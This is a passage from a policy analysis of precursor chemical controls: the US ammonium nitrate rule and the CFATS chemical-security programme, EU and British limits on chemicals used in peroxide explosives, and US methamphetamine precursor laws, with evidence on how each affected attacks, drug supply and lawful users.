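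DHS's only public explanation for the delay was that it was unsure which products to cover. After reading the comments on its 2011 proposal, it decided it needed more data, and in July 2012 it commissioned tests from Sandia National Laboratories. It released redacted results on 3 June 2019. According to DHS's *Notice of Availability of Redacted Ammonium Nitrate Security Program Technical Assessments Report* (2019), Sandia detonated smaller quantities and weaker mixtures than the proposed rule would have covered. Experts from five federal departments and offices reviewed the work and concluded the evidence could support a lower concentration limit.

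The tests made the rule harder to finish. Lower limits would cover more products and more small purchases, which would probably raise the cost above the 2011 estimate, but keeping the old limits would leave out products that the government's own tests had shown to be hazardous. DHS asked for comments on the science and the economic effects, and the comment period closed in September 2019.

DHS has since said that it plans a supplementary proposal. In August 2024 it still listed the programme among its rules at the proposal stage, but by September 2025 it had moved the programme to "long-term actions", with the date of the next step "To Be Determined" (DHS 2025). Federal agencies list these separately from active actions, and GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* counts 808 long-term actions across the government and 2,518 active ones. The need for test data explains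 the delay until 2019, but not the next six years of delay.

### Security at chemical plants

The federal government regulated large stocks to prevent theft. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which covered more than 300 chemicals, including ammonium nitrate. A plant that held more than a set amount of any of them had to report it, and DHS then decided whether the plant was high-risk. In 2023 DHS considered about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities, or 7 percent, high-risk, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Chemical Security*, published on 8 September 2026.

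High-risk plants had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, access, computer security and staff checks. Federal inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and could order a plant to correct its failings. CFATS made ammonium nitrate harder to steal from a big site, but it did not limit whom a plant could sell to.

CFATS also rested on a temporary law. Congress had renewed it four times, according to *Congress Must Act*, an appeal from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two more years. On 26 July, shortly before the recess, opponents in the Senate blocked a motion to take up the bill, and the programme's authority ended on 28 July.

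*The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) reports that Senator Rand Paul told the Senate that CFATS burdened businesses, kept new firms out of the industry and duplicated the work of other agencies. In 2021, GAO had compared CFATS with eight other federal programmes and found that six of them had some overlapping requirements. It also found possible gaps, because the law exempted certain facilities from CFATS.

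The companies' trade association wanted the programme back, which is good evidence that its members found the costs bearable. But it does not fully answer Paul, because established firms may not mind a rule that keeps out smaller competitors.

Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that when CFATS lapsed, CISA cancelled inspections and moved about 100 inspectors to voluntary work. CISA's voluntary programme, ChemLock, offers plants free advice, training and site visits. In its 2026 budget proposal, the administration asked to end ChemLock and to cut $40 million and 178 posts. Its reasons, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment* (2026), were the end of CFATS and the delay to the ammonium nitrate rule, which the staff in those posts might have enforced.

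GAO found that the number of active CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. ChemLock continued, but without most of its site visits. Companies told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call. One said its former CISA contact had brought together police, firefighters and a railway company when a campfire spread to the plant's fence.

CISA officials and the industry representatives GAO interviewed agreed that the most serious loss was the check on plant workers. Under CFATS, the government continuously checked about 500,000 people with access to sensitive areas against the terrorist watchlist. Over the life of the programme, it found 13 on the list. Companies cannot do this themselves because they have no access to the list.

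The checks cost CISA about $500,000 a year for some eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match, not counting the companies' own costs. A match does not show that the person meant to attack a plant or steal from it. But the checks may also have discouraged people from applying for jobs, and those people would not appear in the count of matches.

GAO recommended that CISA find a way to let plants volunteer to have their staff checked, and ask Congress for the authority if necessary. DHS rejected the recommendation, saying it no longer had the legal framework behind CFATS. Officials had also warned that a voluntary scheme could attract far more plants than the old one and would raise privacy problems.

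Nobody has measured how the lapse affected security. CISA told GAO that it had not assessed the effects, and the agency no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could use. Its inspectors used to find faults such as incomplete alarm systems and missing background checks, so some plants have probably become less secure, though nobody knows how many of those faults would have led to a theft.

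Congress had not restored CFATS by the time GAO reported, more than three years after the lapse. Representative Andrew Garbarino had proposed an amendment to a homeland security spending bill that would have set aside $70 million to run the programme. Representative Laurel Lee had tried to restore it through a defence bill, according to the compliance firm 3E. Garbarino now chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, which requested the GAO report. Paul chairs its Senate counterpart, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He spoke against the programme in 2023, and a renewal would probably need his support.

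### Whether the absence of a second attack shows success

The federal control on ammonium nitrate sales never took effect, so it cannot explain why two decades passed without another bombing on the scale of Oklahoma City. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) cannot explain the first twelve of those years either, because they did not yet exist.

Very large bombings are so rare that chance could account for much of the quiet period. The same is true of the years since CFATS ended. Even if the programme had been the only thing preventing such attacks, and one would occur every ten years on average without it, there would still be a 74 percent chance of three years without an attack after the lapse. A few years without a bombing would therefore not prove Paul right.

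State laws and the voluntary scheme are more plausible explanations than the federal rules, because they did affect sales. Sellers who had become more alert may have turned away a bomber, or a bomber may have avoided the fertilizer because buying it would leave a record. But better police work, or fewer people wanting to carry out such an attack, would have produced the same result.

Smaller bombings continued, and the National Academies committee pointed to attacks with homemade bombs in New York and New Jersey in 2016. It also accepted that restrictions on chemicals could not eliminate the threat while black and smokeless powders, which are themselves explosives, were readily available. Controls that made bulk ingredients hard to get could explain why there were small bombings but no large ones, but attackers may also have come to prefer smaller bombs for other reasons.

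Refused sales, thefts and suspicious enquiries would be more informative than bombings because they happen more often. A researcher could compare them in neighbouring states before and after one state began to register buyers. The Ammonium Nitrate Security Program would have collected some of these figures nationally, including how many applicants failed the watchlist check and how much fertilizer sellers reported stolen.

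## European limits on chemicals used in peroxide explosives

Attackers in London in 2005, Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017 made peroxide explosives from household and hairdressing products bought in small amounts. The name comes from hydrogen peroxide, a common bleach and disinfectant. The fertilizer controls were a poor model for these explosives, because someone buying a bottle of hair bleach does not stand out the way a stranger ordering a tonne of ammonium nitrate does among a dealer's regular customers.

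The sellers are also harder to reach. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) notes that weak forms of explosive precursors are found in printer ink, shampoo, pesticides and carpet cleaner, and that their supply chain is much more complex than the one for drug precursors. No single company held the position that Fatima did in Pakistan. The EU therefore regulates the last sale, from a shop or website to a private buyer, mainly by limiting the strength of the products the public can have.

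### The 2013 regulation

Before 2013, only three EU countries had laws aimed specifically at explosive precursors, and six had voluntary measures. Shops often sold hydrogen peroxide and acids at higher strengths than household uses required, so legislators could limit the strength and still leave most private buyers with a product that worked.

Regulation 98/2013, which applied from September 2014, divided the chemicals into two lists. The first list contained seven restricted chemicals, which private buyers could not have above a set concentration unless their country made an exception. The limit for hydrogen peroxide was 12 percent. The second list contained eight reportable chemicals, including acetone and several fertilizers, and the Commission added three more in 2016. Anyone could still buy these, but sellers had to report suspicious purchases and significant thefts of chemicals on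 either list.

In 2010 the Commission proposed a single licensing system for the EU. The final law instead let each country choose a ban, a licence or, for three of the chemicals, a register of sales.

Registers did little to stop suicide bombers, who had no reason to fear that the police would identify them afterwards. The Commission reported many cases in which investigators discovered after an attack that the bombers had registered purchases under their real names. The entries might have given the police some warning, but most countries with registers had no system for checking them. The proposed American register for ammonium nitrate would have had much the same weakness.

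### What changed in 2021

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) replaced the earlier law on 1 February 2021 and ended registration. Private buyers now need a licence to acquire, import, possess or use a restricted chemical above its limit. Governments can issue licences for only four of the nine restricted chemicals: hydrogen peroxide, nitromethane, nitric acid and sulfuric acid. Licences for hydrogen peroxide cover concentrations up to 35 percent.

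The other five are ammonium nitrate and four chlorates and perchlorates, and private buyers may not have any of them above the limit. For the chlorates and perchlorates, this restriction caused the public little inconvenience, because almost nobody had applied for them in the countries that offered licences.

Officials who receive an application must consider whether a weaker product would be enough and whether the applicant can store the chemical safely. They must also carry out security screening, including a criminal background check, according to EUbusiness. Under the old law, countries set their own criteria, and some did not check criminal records systematically.

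Sulfuric acid and ammonium nitrate moved from the reportable list to the restricted one. The Commission wanted to restrict sulfuric acid because bomb-makers had used it in several recent attacks and other criminals had used it to injure people directly. It estimated that private buyers accounted for only about 0.5 percent of sales. The change for ammonium nitrate mainly tidied up the law, since the EU's general chemical safety law already kept the stronger grades from the public. Farmers count as professional users and can still buy it.

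The 2019 regulation also tightened the rules for business customers. The earlier law did not define a professional user, so any company could have restricted chemicals even if its work did not require them, and some attackers had obtained them by falsely claiming a professional use. Sellers must now ask business customers for identification, their line of work and the chemical's intended use, and must keep the answers for 18 months.

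The old rules applied to internet sales without mentioning them, and some online sellers did not think the rules covered them. The new regulation explicitly includes online sellers. It also gives duties to online marketplaces, which are websites where other firms sell goods. A marketplace must help ensure that its sellers check their customers, and it must itself detect and report suspicious transactions.

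The system is still slow to restrict new chemicals. The Commission proposed restricting sulfuric acid in April 2018, and the restriction took effect almost three years later. The Commission had also asked for the power to add restricted chemicals without full legislation, but the final law let it change only the concentration limits and the reportable list. If bomb-makers switch to a chemical on neither list, the EU can require sellers to report suspicious purchases fairly quickly, but it cannot quickly restrict the chemical's sale.

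### Great Britain

Great Britain chose licences for all the restricted chemicals in 2014 and kept that system after the United Kingdom left the EU. The Home Office, the interior ministry, issues the licences under the Poisons Act 1972. British residents can still apply for licences for chemicals that EU countries may no longer license to private buyers, such as the chlorates. The British government also restricted sulfuric acid before the EU did, adding it to the licensing system in 2018.

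On 1 October 2023 the government extended the licence requirement to hexamine and two acids, and Northern Ireland decided in 2025 to do the same. The EU's 2019 regulation restricts none of the three. The 2023 changes also required sellers to record more about their business customers and required online marketplaces to report suspicious transactions. Both of these requirements brought Britain closer to the EU. According to *Consultation on control of explosive precursors* (2025), Northern Ireland applies the EU regulation under its post-Brexit trading arrangements, alongside its own older rules.

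Britain therefore covers more chemicals than the EU but is more willing to make exceptions. The American committee that compared bans, licences and registers would have expected this to give British officials more information about private users but to do somewhat less to keep the chemicals from attackers. In the 2018 assessment, six of the national authorities that reported on their licensing systems said licensing was efficient and was the measure they preferred. But they were judging their own systems and had no comparison with what a ban would have achieved.

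The Commission also cited the yearly fall in licence applications as a sign of success, because it suggested that people were switching to weaker products. This is plausible because manufacturers had begun to sell weaker versions. But licences could last up to three years, so many holders would not have needed to reapply each year, and some people may have ignored the rule instead of applying.

### Uneven enforcement

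In February 2018, twelve EU countries banned all seven restricted chemicals for private buyers, eight allowed them all under licence, and the other eight combined different systems. Even countries with the same system applied it differently. Some granted licences by default, while others required a reason to grant one. Approval rates ranged from 1 to 86 percent.

These differences mattered because the EU has few internal border checks. One country told the European Commission of at least six cases in which people from countries with stricter rules had come to it to obtain precursors. Sellers or officials recognized the purchases as suspicious, and the police made arrests. These cases show that some buyers did cross borders, as critics of the Northern Irish ban had predicted in 1972, but they don't show how many others went unnoticed.

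Many countries did not inspect sellers systematically, and penalties varied widely. Some shops did not know that they stocked regulated products, and manufacturers and shops often each thought the other was responsible for labelling. A uniform law can remove differences between countries in what private buyers may have. The 2019 regulation removed some of them by ending registers and setting common criteria for licences. It also requires governments to set up inspection authorities, but each country still decides how much to spend on them.

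### The cost to lawful users

The Commission found that the 2013 rules had caused no significant losses in the supply chain, partly because firms had switched to other products. The value of EU manufacturers' hydrogen peroxide sales rose by 24 percent over the period it studied. This is unsurprising because most of the chemical goes to industry, which the limits do not affect. The evidence on shops is much weaker, because the Commission's contractor sent a survey to 273 businesses and received 24 replies, few of them from retailers.

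Private users paid between 12 and 45 euros for a licence in most countries that required one, and a decision took between 28 days and three months. Licence holders sometimes struggled to find a shop that still sold the product. National authorities reported that alternatives existed for many, if not most, of the known lawful uses, but those alternatives do not help someone whose hobby is chemistry itself.

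Elias Chalwatzis, from Bensheim in Germany, started a petition on the website openPetition in June 2025. *Stop the EU Explosives Precursors Regulation* argues that the law harms students, teachers and hobby chemists, and that there is no public evidence that it has prevented any attack. Schools and universities can still buy the chemicals as professional users, so the restriction mainly affects people who work at home.

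The claim about evidence is overstated. According to the Commission, a shop's report of a suspicious purchase helped German police stop a planned attack on a cycle race in Frankfurt in 2015. But this example supports the duty to report, which the EU could keep without the limits on private buyers. The limits themselves are harder to justify from public evidence, because a person who cannot find a chemical and gives up leaves no record.

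### The evidence on attacks

The first regulation already restricted hydrogen peroxide when bombers struck Paris, Brussels and Manchester. These attacks and a bombing in Ansbach, Germany, killed at least 195 people and injured more than 1,000 between November 2015 and May 2017. Most of the victims in Paris were shot, so the toll from the explosives was lower. The Commission acknowledged that terrorists had often obtained regulated chemicals without having to steal them.

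The Commission also reported some signs of progress. Fewer products containing the restricted chemicals were on sale, and some countries recorded a marked drop in police cases involving precursors. But it warned that it might be too early to judge the law and that useful statistics were rare. It could not publish details of the chemicals in recent attacks without drawing on classified information, so outsiders cannot check whether bomb-makers were using stronger products from before 2014, buying illegally or making do with weaker ones.

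Terrorism in the EU was very different in 2025. The *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), from the EU police agency Europol, counts 45 terrorist attacks that year, of which 22 were completed, 20 foiled and 3 failed. Stabbings were the most common method.

| Method | Attacks in 2025, including foiled and failed |
|---|---|
| Stabbing | 15 |
| Bombing | 11 |
| Arson | 7 |
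| Shooting | 5 |
| Damage to property | 2 |
| Vehicle ramming | 1 |
| Not specified | 4 |

Europol does not give the type of explosive, so its figures don't show how many of the 11 bombings involved peroxide explosives. Its accounts of the different groups show that only three completed attacks used bombs. Left-wing or anarchist attackers carried out all three, against property, and injured no one. Jihadists, who were behind the attacks in Paris, Brussels and Manchester, completed nine attacks in 2025, eight with knives and one with a car.

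Bombings made up 24 percent of attacks in 2025, while about 40 percent of attacks in 2015 and 2016 involved explosives. These shares are only roughly comparable because the earlier one includes the United Kingdom, where dissident republicans were still planting bombs in Northern Ireland, and covers commercial and military explosives as well as homemade ones. The fall in deaths is clearer. The completed attacks of 2025 killed six people in total.

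### Why homemade bombs became less deadly

The 2019 regulation cannot have started the decline. Manchester was the last bombing in the EU to kill large numbers of people, and it happened almost four years before the regulation applied. A later European Commission report lists two attacks with homemade explosives after Manchester, at Parsons Green station in London in September 2017 and in Lyon in 2019, neither of which killed anyone. The 2013 rules may have become more effective with time, as shops ran down old stocks and governments improved enforcement after the Commission urged them to in October 2017. But Islamic State, the jihadist group behind the Paris and Brussels attacks, also lost its main cities in Iraq and Syria in 2017, and with them much of its ability to train people for attacks in Europe.

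Training matters because a recipe does not provide practical experience. Europol had found that some attackers in those years received guidance from more experienced bomb-makers. Europol says in its report on 2025 that jihadists still discussed complex attacks but lacked the experience or contacts to carry them out. This would explain the use of knives even if the chemicals were as easy to buy as before. Europol also says that people preparing attacks still relied on publicly available precursors.

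Police and intelligence services also seem to stop bombings more often than other attacks. In 2025, attackers completed 27 percent of bombings (3 of 11) and 56 percent of other attacks (19 of 34). A bomb takes time to prepare, which gives the authorities more chances to notice. In September 2025, Belgian authorities detected two young men through their internet searches as they were trying to make explosives. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since a person thinking about using a kitchen knife may leave nothing for the police to find and never be counted as a foiled attack.

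Better intelligence and input controls partly overlap as explanations. The Frankfurt plot came to light because a bomber had to buy chemicals and a shop reported the purchase. If the rules slow preparation or force buyers to approach more sellers, the police may get credit for plots that the rules helped to expose. In the Belgian case, however, the searches would have exposed the men whether or not chemicals were restricted.

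There were 24 jihadist attacks, including foiled ones, in both 2024 and 2025, so jihadists have not stopped trying. Displacement from bombs to knives would save lives. The eight stabbings in 2025 killed three people and injured 24, while the single bomb in Manchester killed 22. Displacement to vehicles is less reassuring, since a truck driver killed 86 people in Nice in July 2016, more than any of the peroxide bombings of that period. The car attack in Munich in February 2025 killed two people and injured 57.

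Europol also reports continued misuse of heavy fireworks and attempts to obtain military explosives such as hand grenades. Attackers can use either without making explosives from chemicals, and the precursor rules cover neither. The Commission considered adding fireworks to the rules in 2018 but dropped the idea at an early stage. In February 2025, members of a German right-wing group aimed a battery of fireworks at a refugee shelter. Europol gives no totals for fireworks or grenades, so it is unclear whether they have replaced many homemade bombs or whether attackers use them for other reasons, such as convenience.

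Attackers who still make explosives may be changing their ingredients. Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)* reports that the European Commission announced a revision of the 2019 regulation in July 2024 and held a public consultation from March to June 2025. In the consultation, *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, the Commission asked how serious the threat from "alternative explosives precursors" was and how to control them. In the EU's internal security strategy, set out in *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025), the Commission promised to extend the rules to more high-risk chemicals. This suggests that officials take seriously the possibility that attackers will switch to other chemicals, though they may also want to restrict some chemicals before anyone in Europe misuses them. The Commission had considered and rejected that approach in 2018.

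## United States controls on methamphetamine precursors, 1989 to 2010

Methamphetamine provides a better test of precursor controls than bombings, which are too rare to show clearly whether the European limits on bomb-making chemicals work. American hospitals, police forces and crime laboratories produce monthly figures on the drug, and the United States tightened its controls repeatedly between 1989 and 2010. The early rules, aimed mainly at wholesalers, cut the supply sharply for a year or two. The later rules on pharmacies closed many small illegal laboratories, but by then users could get methamphetamine from Mexico instead.

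### From bulk powder to the pharmacy counter

American producers made methamphetamine from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which drug companies put in cold and sinus medicines. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes turning these precursors into methamphetamine as relatively simple, though dangerous. Making the precursors themselves takes a complex, large-scale industrial process, so illegal producers had to divert them from legitimate trade. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which summarizes reporting by the Portland Oregonian, puts the number of factories making them at nine worldwide, few enough to be a chokepoint.

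The Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988, which took effect in November 1989, regulated ephedrine and pseudoephedrine only as bulk powder. Each later rule covered a product that an earlier one had left out.

| In force | Rule | What it added | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act | Bulk ephedrine and pseudoephedrine | Tablets |
| August 1995 | Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act | Tablets with ephedrine as the only active ingredient | Tablets that combined ephedrine with another medicine |
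| October 1996 | Comprehensive Methamphetamine Control Act, first phase | Combination tablets with ephedrine | Pseudoephedrine tablets |
| October 1997 | The same act, second phase | Pseudoephedrine tablets | Blister packs |
| October 2001 | Methamphetamine Anti-Proliferation Act | A cut in the retail limit from 24 grams to 9 | Blister packs |
| 2004 to 2006 | Laws in 35 states | Limits on cold medicines at the shop | States without such a law |
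| April to October 2006 | Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act | Similar limits in every state | The finished drug from abroad |

Congress had exempted blister packs, the foil-and-plastic sheets in which shops sell most cold tablets, from regulation for the sake of ordinary customers. Dobkin and colleagues report that after each federal law, producers switched to a source that was still unregulated, and eventually to these packs. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) recorded almost 24,000 methamphetamine incidents in the United States in 2004, according to Mexico News Daily's *Methamphetamine is new drug of choice in Mexico's domestic market*. That figure includes dump sites and abandoned equipment as well as working laboratories.

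The 35 states that acted before the 2006 federal act all limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most also required identification, and 24 required a logbook of buyers, the forerunner of today's electronic tracking. The federal act applied all four measures nationwide. Two states, Oregon in July 2006 and Mississippi in July 2010, went further and required a doctor's prescription.

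### The wholesale controls

James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu measured the effects of the first four rules on hospital admissions in a 2003 study and on arrests in a 2005 study. Both studies used interrupted time series analysis of monthly figures. In 2009, they and Russell Callaghan did the same for methamphetamine purity. Giommoni and colleagues list the results.

| Rule, by year in force | Hospital admissions, California | Arrests, California | Purity, mainland United States |
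|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | down 35% | down 44% | down 17 points |
| 1995 | down 48% | down 51% | down 68 points |
| 1996 | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| 1997 | down 53% | down 60% | down 29 points |

Admissions in Arizona and Nevada also fell after the 1995 and 1997 rules, by 25 to 77 percent. The market recovered between these falls, so they do not add up to one large permanent decline. After the 1995 rule, admissions began to rise again after six months. Recovery from the 1989 rule was slower, with purity starting to rise after three years and passing 80 percent of its old level within five.

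The 1996 rule is a useful check on the method. It covered combination tablets that large producers seldom used, and the statistical model that showed large effects for the other three rules showed none for this one. If the model tended to register ordinary fluctuations as effects, it would probably have shown one in 1996 too.

Other drugs provide a second check on the arrest and purity results, but the hospital admissions study had no comparison series. After the 1995 and 1997 rules, arrests for other drugs did not change, and the purity of heroin and cocaine barely changed. After the 1989 rule, purity and arrests fell for both heroin and cocaine, while marijuana arrests did not fall. An effective law would produce this pattern, because the rule also covered chemicals used to make heroin and cocaine. A shift in police attention away from hard drugs could also explain the fall in arrests,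 but it would less easily explain the lower purity.

The size of the 1997 effect is less certain than the table suggests. In 2013 a separate team led by William Ponicki analysed arrests in California and found a fall of 52 percent after the 1995 rule, almost exactly matching Cunningham and Liu's estimate. For the 1997 rule, the team found an initial fall of only 17 percent and a further fall of about 21 percent a year later, while Cunningham and Liu had found a fall of 60 percent.

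Giommoni criticizes several of the Cunningham team's later studies but finds the work on the 1990s rules convincing, partly because two economists using different data reached similar results. Their study also raises the question of whether the 1995 law was responsible for the effects they found.

### The 1995 supplier closure

In mid-1995 the authorities shut down two suppliers that had been diverting precursors to illegal producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. If the price is per gram as sold, the price per pure gram rose to 13.5 times its earlier level (3 × 90/20).

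In California, hospital admissions for amphetamines fell by 50 percent and treatment admissions by 35 percent. The share of arrested people who tested positive for methamphetamine fell by 55 percent. The tests showed no change for marijuana, heroin or cocaine, so users do not seem to have switched to those drugs.

Felony arrests for methamphetamine halved, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. Police and politicians often blame the drug for both. Either the drug caused less crime than they thought, or people who kept using it stole more to pay the higher price.

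The price returned to normal within four months, but purity, admissions and arrests took up to 18 months to approach their old levels. Anyone watching only the price would have concluded that the shortage was over while dealers were still selling a diluted drug.

The closure came weeks before the August 1995 law took effect, so nobody can separate their effects. This matters to a government deciding which to copy, because the law applied to thousands of businesses, while the closure was an operation against two. The rules and the operation may also have depended on each other, because the 1988 act had empowered officials to inspect suppliers' records and suspend their imports. Giommoni and colleagues note that none of the 26 studies in their review examined enforcement closely.

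The size of the shock suggests these two firms had supplied much of the illegal market. The recovery suggests producers needed about a year and a half to replace them.

### Cold medicines and small laboratories

By 2004 the target had changed from wholesalers to people who bought cold tablets in shops and made small amounts of the drug at home. The state laws are easier to evaluate than the earlier federal ones because they began at different times. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg used those differences to compare states that already had a law with states that did not yet have one. Their model has roughly this form:

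y(s,t) = a(s) + m(t) + g(s,t) + c·L(s,t) + e(s,t)

Here y(s,t) is an outcome such as the number of laboratories found in state s in month t. a(s) captures lasting differences between states, m(t) captures changes that affect the whole country in a given month, and g(s,t) is each state's own trend. L(s,t) is 1 once the state has a law and 0 before, c is the effect of the law, and e(s,t) is random variation. A national change, such as a new DEA campaign, goes into m(t) and does not distort the estimate of c.

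The researchers estimated that the laws reduced the number of laboratories by 36 percent and domestic production by about 25 percent. The production estimate is lower because the fall was greatest among small laboratories. By these estimates, the laboratories that disappeared had made, on average, about 70 percent as much as a typical laboratory, so the laws cannot have stopped only the very smallest producers.

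The laws had no detectable effect on the drug's purity-adjusted price, the share of positive drug tests among employees and hospital patients, or the number of arrests for possessing or selling this class of drugs. The test results are a reasonable substitute for surveys of drug use, which were too small to give monthly figures for each state. But the employee test data ended in April 2006, less than a year after some of the laws took effect.

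A 2011 study by Duane McBride and colleagues estimated a much larger fall in laboratories, of 65 percent. It attributed a 48 percent reduction to state laws and a 33 percent reduction to federal purchase limits, which together leave 35 percent of the original number (0.52 × 0.67). Dobkin and colleagues think their estimate is more reliable because they included every state, used a longer period and allowed more fully for national changes. Laboratory counts also depend on how hard the police look, which neither study could observe directly.

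The evidence on prescription laws comes from two states with different results. James Cunningham's team found that laboratory seizures in Oregon fell by 47 percent after May 2005, when the state restricted all pseudoephedrine products to pharmacies and required a logbook. Oregon's 2006 prescription rule had no further effect, probably because few laboratories were left to close. Mississippi's 2005 shop rules cut seizures by 63 percent, and its 2010 prescription rule cut them by another 50 percent. Seizures in nearby states without new rules did not change.

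A different Cunningham, the economist Scott Cunningham, studied the Mississippi prescription law with two colleagues. In *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015) compared the state with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other states chosen to match Mississippi before the law. They estimated that the law prevented 2,637 of the about 3,400 small laboratories Mississippi would otherwise have had, a reduction of 77 percent. They found no evidence that it affected the price of methamphetamine. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that the law was unlikely to change use much because production could move out of state.

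### Imports from Mexico

Mexican producers had been increasing their share of the United States market for years before the first state law. After the 1996 rule, the number of Californians entering treatment who smoked the drug rose by 40 percent. Users typically smoked Mexican methamphetamine and injected the American product, so James Cunningham's team interpreted the increase as a sign of growing imports. One study of the 2001 rule found that purity rose by 9 percentage points afterwards and the price fell, whereas a shortage would have lowered purity and raised the price.

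The state pharmacy laws sped up the move to imported methamphetamine but did not start it. According to a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing (2006), the DEA seized about 1,170 kilograms of the drug along the southwest border in 2001 and 2,320 kilograms in 2004, when the first of these laws were just beginning. By 2006 the agency estimated that about 80 percent of the methamphetamine used in the country came from Mexico.

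Freylejer and Orr (2023), in *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets*, compared changes in laboratory seizures across regions to separate the laws' effect from the existing trend. They found that the laws reduced seizures most in the middle of the country. They took this as a sign of imports, because regions differed in how easily they could replace local production with Mexican supplies. Near the border, imports rose from around 60 percent of the market to between 75 and 85 percent, and in the areas farthest from it, they rose from 40 percent to between 60 and 75 percent.

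If total consumption stayed the same, these shares mean that domestic production fell by between a third and about 60 percent, more than the 25 percent that Dobkin and colleagues estimated. Their lower figure would help explain why they saw no effect on use. With American laboratories supplying 40 to 60 percent of the market, losing a quarter of their output would have cut the total supply by only 10 to 15 percent, before counting any extra imports.

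The effects of Canada's controls are harder to fit into this account. Canada introduced licences for ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in January 2003 and further checks on buyers that July, and after each step the purity of methamphetamine in the United States rose by about 15 points. The researchers suggested that purity rose because large Mexican organizations had taken over from smaller producers. But it fell by 14 points after a third rule, covering solvents and acids, in January 2004. Giommoni doubts that three such similar measures, all within a year, could have had such different effects.

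An official assessment reproduced in Drug Policy Facts' *Mexican Methamphetamine Production* credits the sales restrictions with "marked success" against domestic production. The assessment also reports that Mexican groups used the resulting gap to expand as far as the eastern states, and that local police found them harder to identify and investigate than the independent producers they replaced. By 2016, Mexican groups were making about 90 percent of the methamphetamine used in the United States, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2016).

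### How much the price rose

Freylejer and Orr also fitted a model of illegal production to data on laboratory seizures and prices. This is the source of their estimates that the laws of 2004 to 2006 raised domestic costs by 114 to 190 percent and that imports offset 62 to 83 percent of the effect on prices. The remaining rise is

R = (1 − s) × P

where P is the percentage by which the price would have risen if buyers could not have switched to imports, and s is the share of the rise that imports cancelled. Suppose the laws would otherwise have doubled the price of a gram from $100 to $200, so that P is 100 percent. With s at 62 percent the price rises to $138, and with s at 83 percent it rises to $117.

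The results table in Giommoni and colleagues' review gives actual price increases of 30 to 35 percent near the border and 40 to 55 percent in the areas farthest from it, although the text of the review calls the increases "minimal." The percentages in Freylejer and Orr's own abstract support the table. If producers would have passed on the whole rise in costs, those percentages allow an increase of between about 19 percent (17 percent of 114 percent) and about 72 percent (38 percent of 190 percent). The table's figures fall well inside this range, and even a 19 percent increase is more than minimal. Imports removed most of the price effect, but users would still have noticed the rise that remained.

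This still conflicts with Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, who found no rise in prices. Their method may partly explain the difference. Dealers move the drug between states, so a law in one state could have raised prices in neighbouring states too, and comparing those states would then miss some of the increase. Their price data also came from DEA undercover purchases, a source other economists have criticized as unreliable. Freylejer and Orr's figure has a weakness too, because it depends on how well their model describes the behaviour of illegal producers.

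The results on use suggest a small effect. A lasting increase of 30 to 55 percent should have reduced drug use, and therefore the share of positive tests, but that share did not change. A short-lived increase could fit both sets of results.

Any price increase between 2004 and 2006 did not last. Midgette and Reuter (2024) report that methamphetamine is now cheaper and more potent than in the early 1990s. Wagner (2025), a public health researcher at the University of Nevada, told the US Sentencing Commission that its purity was above 90 percent, about the same as before the supplier closure thirty years earlier. Mexican producers reached this level even though Mexico had banned pseudoephedrine in 2008.

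### The gains that lasted

Having fewer laboratories is a benefit even if people use just as much of the drug. Making methamphetamine is hazardous and leaves toxic waste, and a home laboratory also endangers children, neighbours and the police who find it. Dobkin and colleagues therefore count the fall in laboratories as a success in itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Methamphetamine*, child welfare and public safety were among the concerns behind the more than 25 methamphetamine bills that members of Congress introduced before the 2006 act.

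Fewer laboratories probably meant fewer fires, burns and exposed children. The size of that benefit is unclear. The 26 studies that Giommoni and colleagues reviewed measured outcomes such as prices, arrests and hospital admissions, but none counted laboratory fires, burns or children found in laboratories.

A falling number of laboratories can also mean that production has become more concentrated. Worldwide, the number that authorities dismantled fell by 94 percent between 2014 and 2024 while methamphetamine seizures tripled, according to UNODC's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*. UNODC attributes the fall to larger laboratories, moves to countries with weaker controls, and a narrower definition of a laboratory. American families living next door to home laboratories still benefited when those laboratories closed, but some of the waste and danger moved to Mexico along with the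 production.

People may also have shifted away from injecting the drug, the riskiest way to take it. In California, the number of people entering treatment who injected methamphetamine fell by 26 percent after the 1995 rule and was still lower nine years later. Much of the decline was probably due to the spread of Mexican methamphetamine, which people usually smoked. The imports that undid the controls' effect on supply may therefore also have made each dose somewhat less harmful.

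### The cost to people with colds

The purchase limits rarely affect patients. At the usual maximum adult dose of pseudoephedrine, 240 milligrams a day, the federal daily limit of 3.6 grams is enough for 15 days. Having to find an open pharmacy, show identification and sign a logbook is a greater nuisance. A prescription rule is a much greater burden, because someone with a blocked nose has to see a doctor or use a different medicine.

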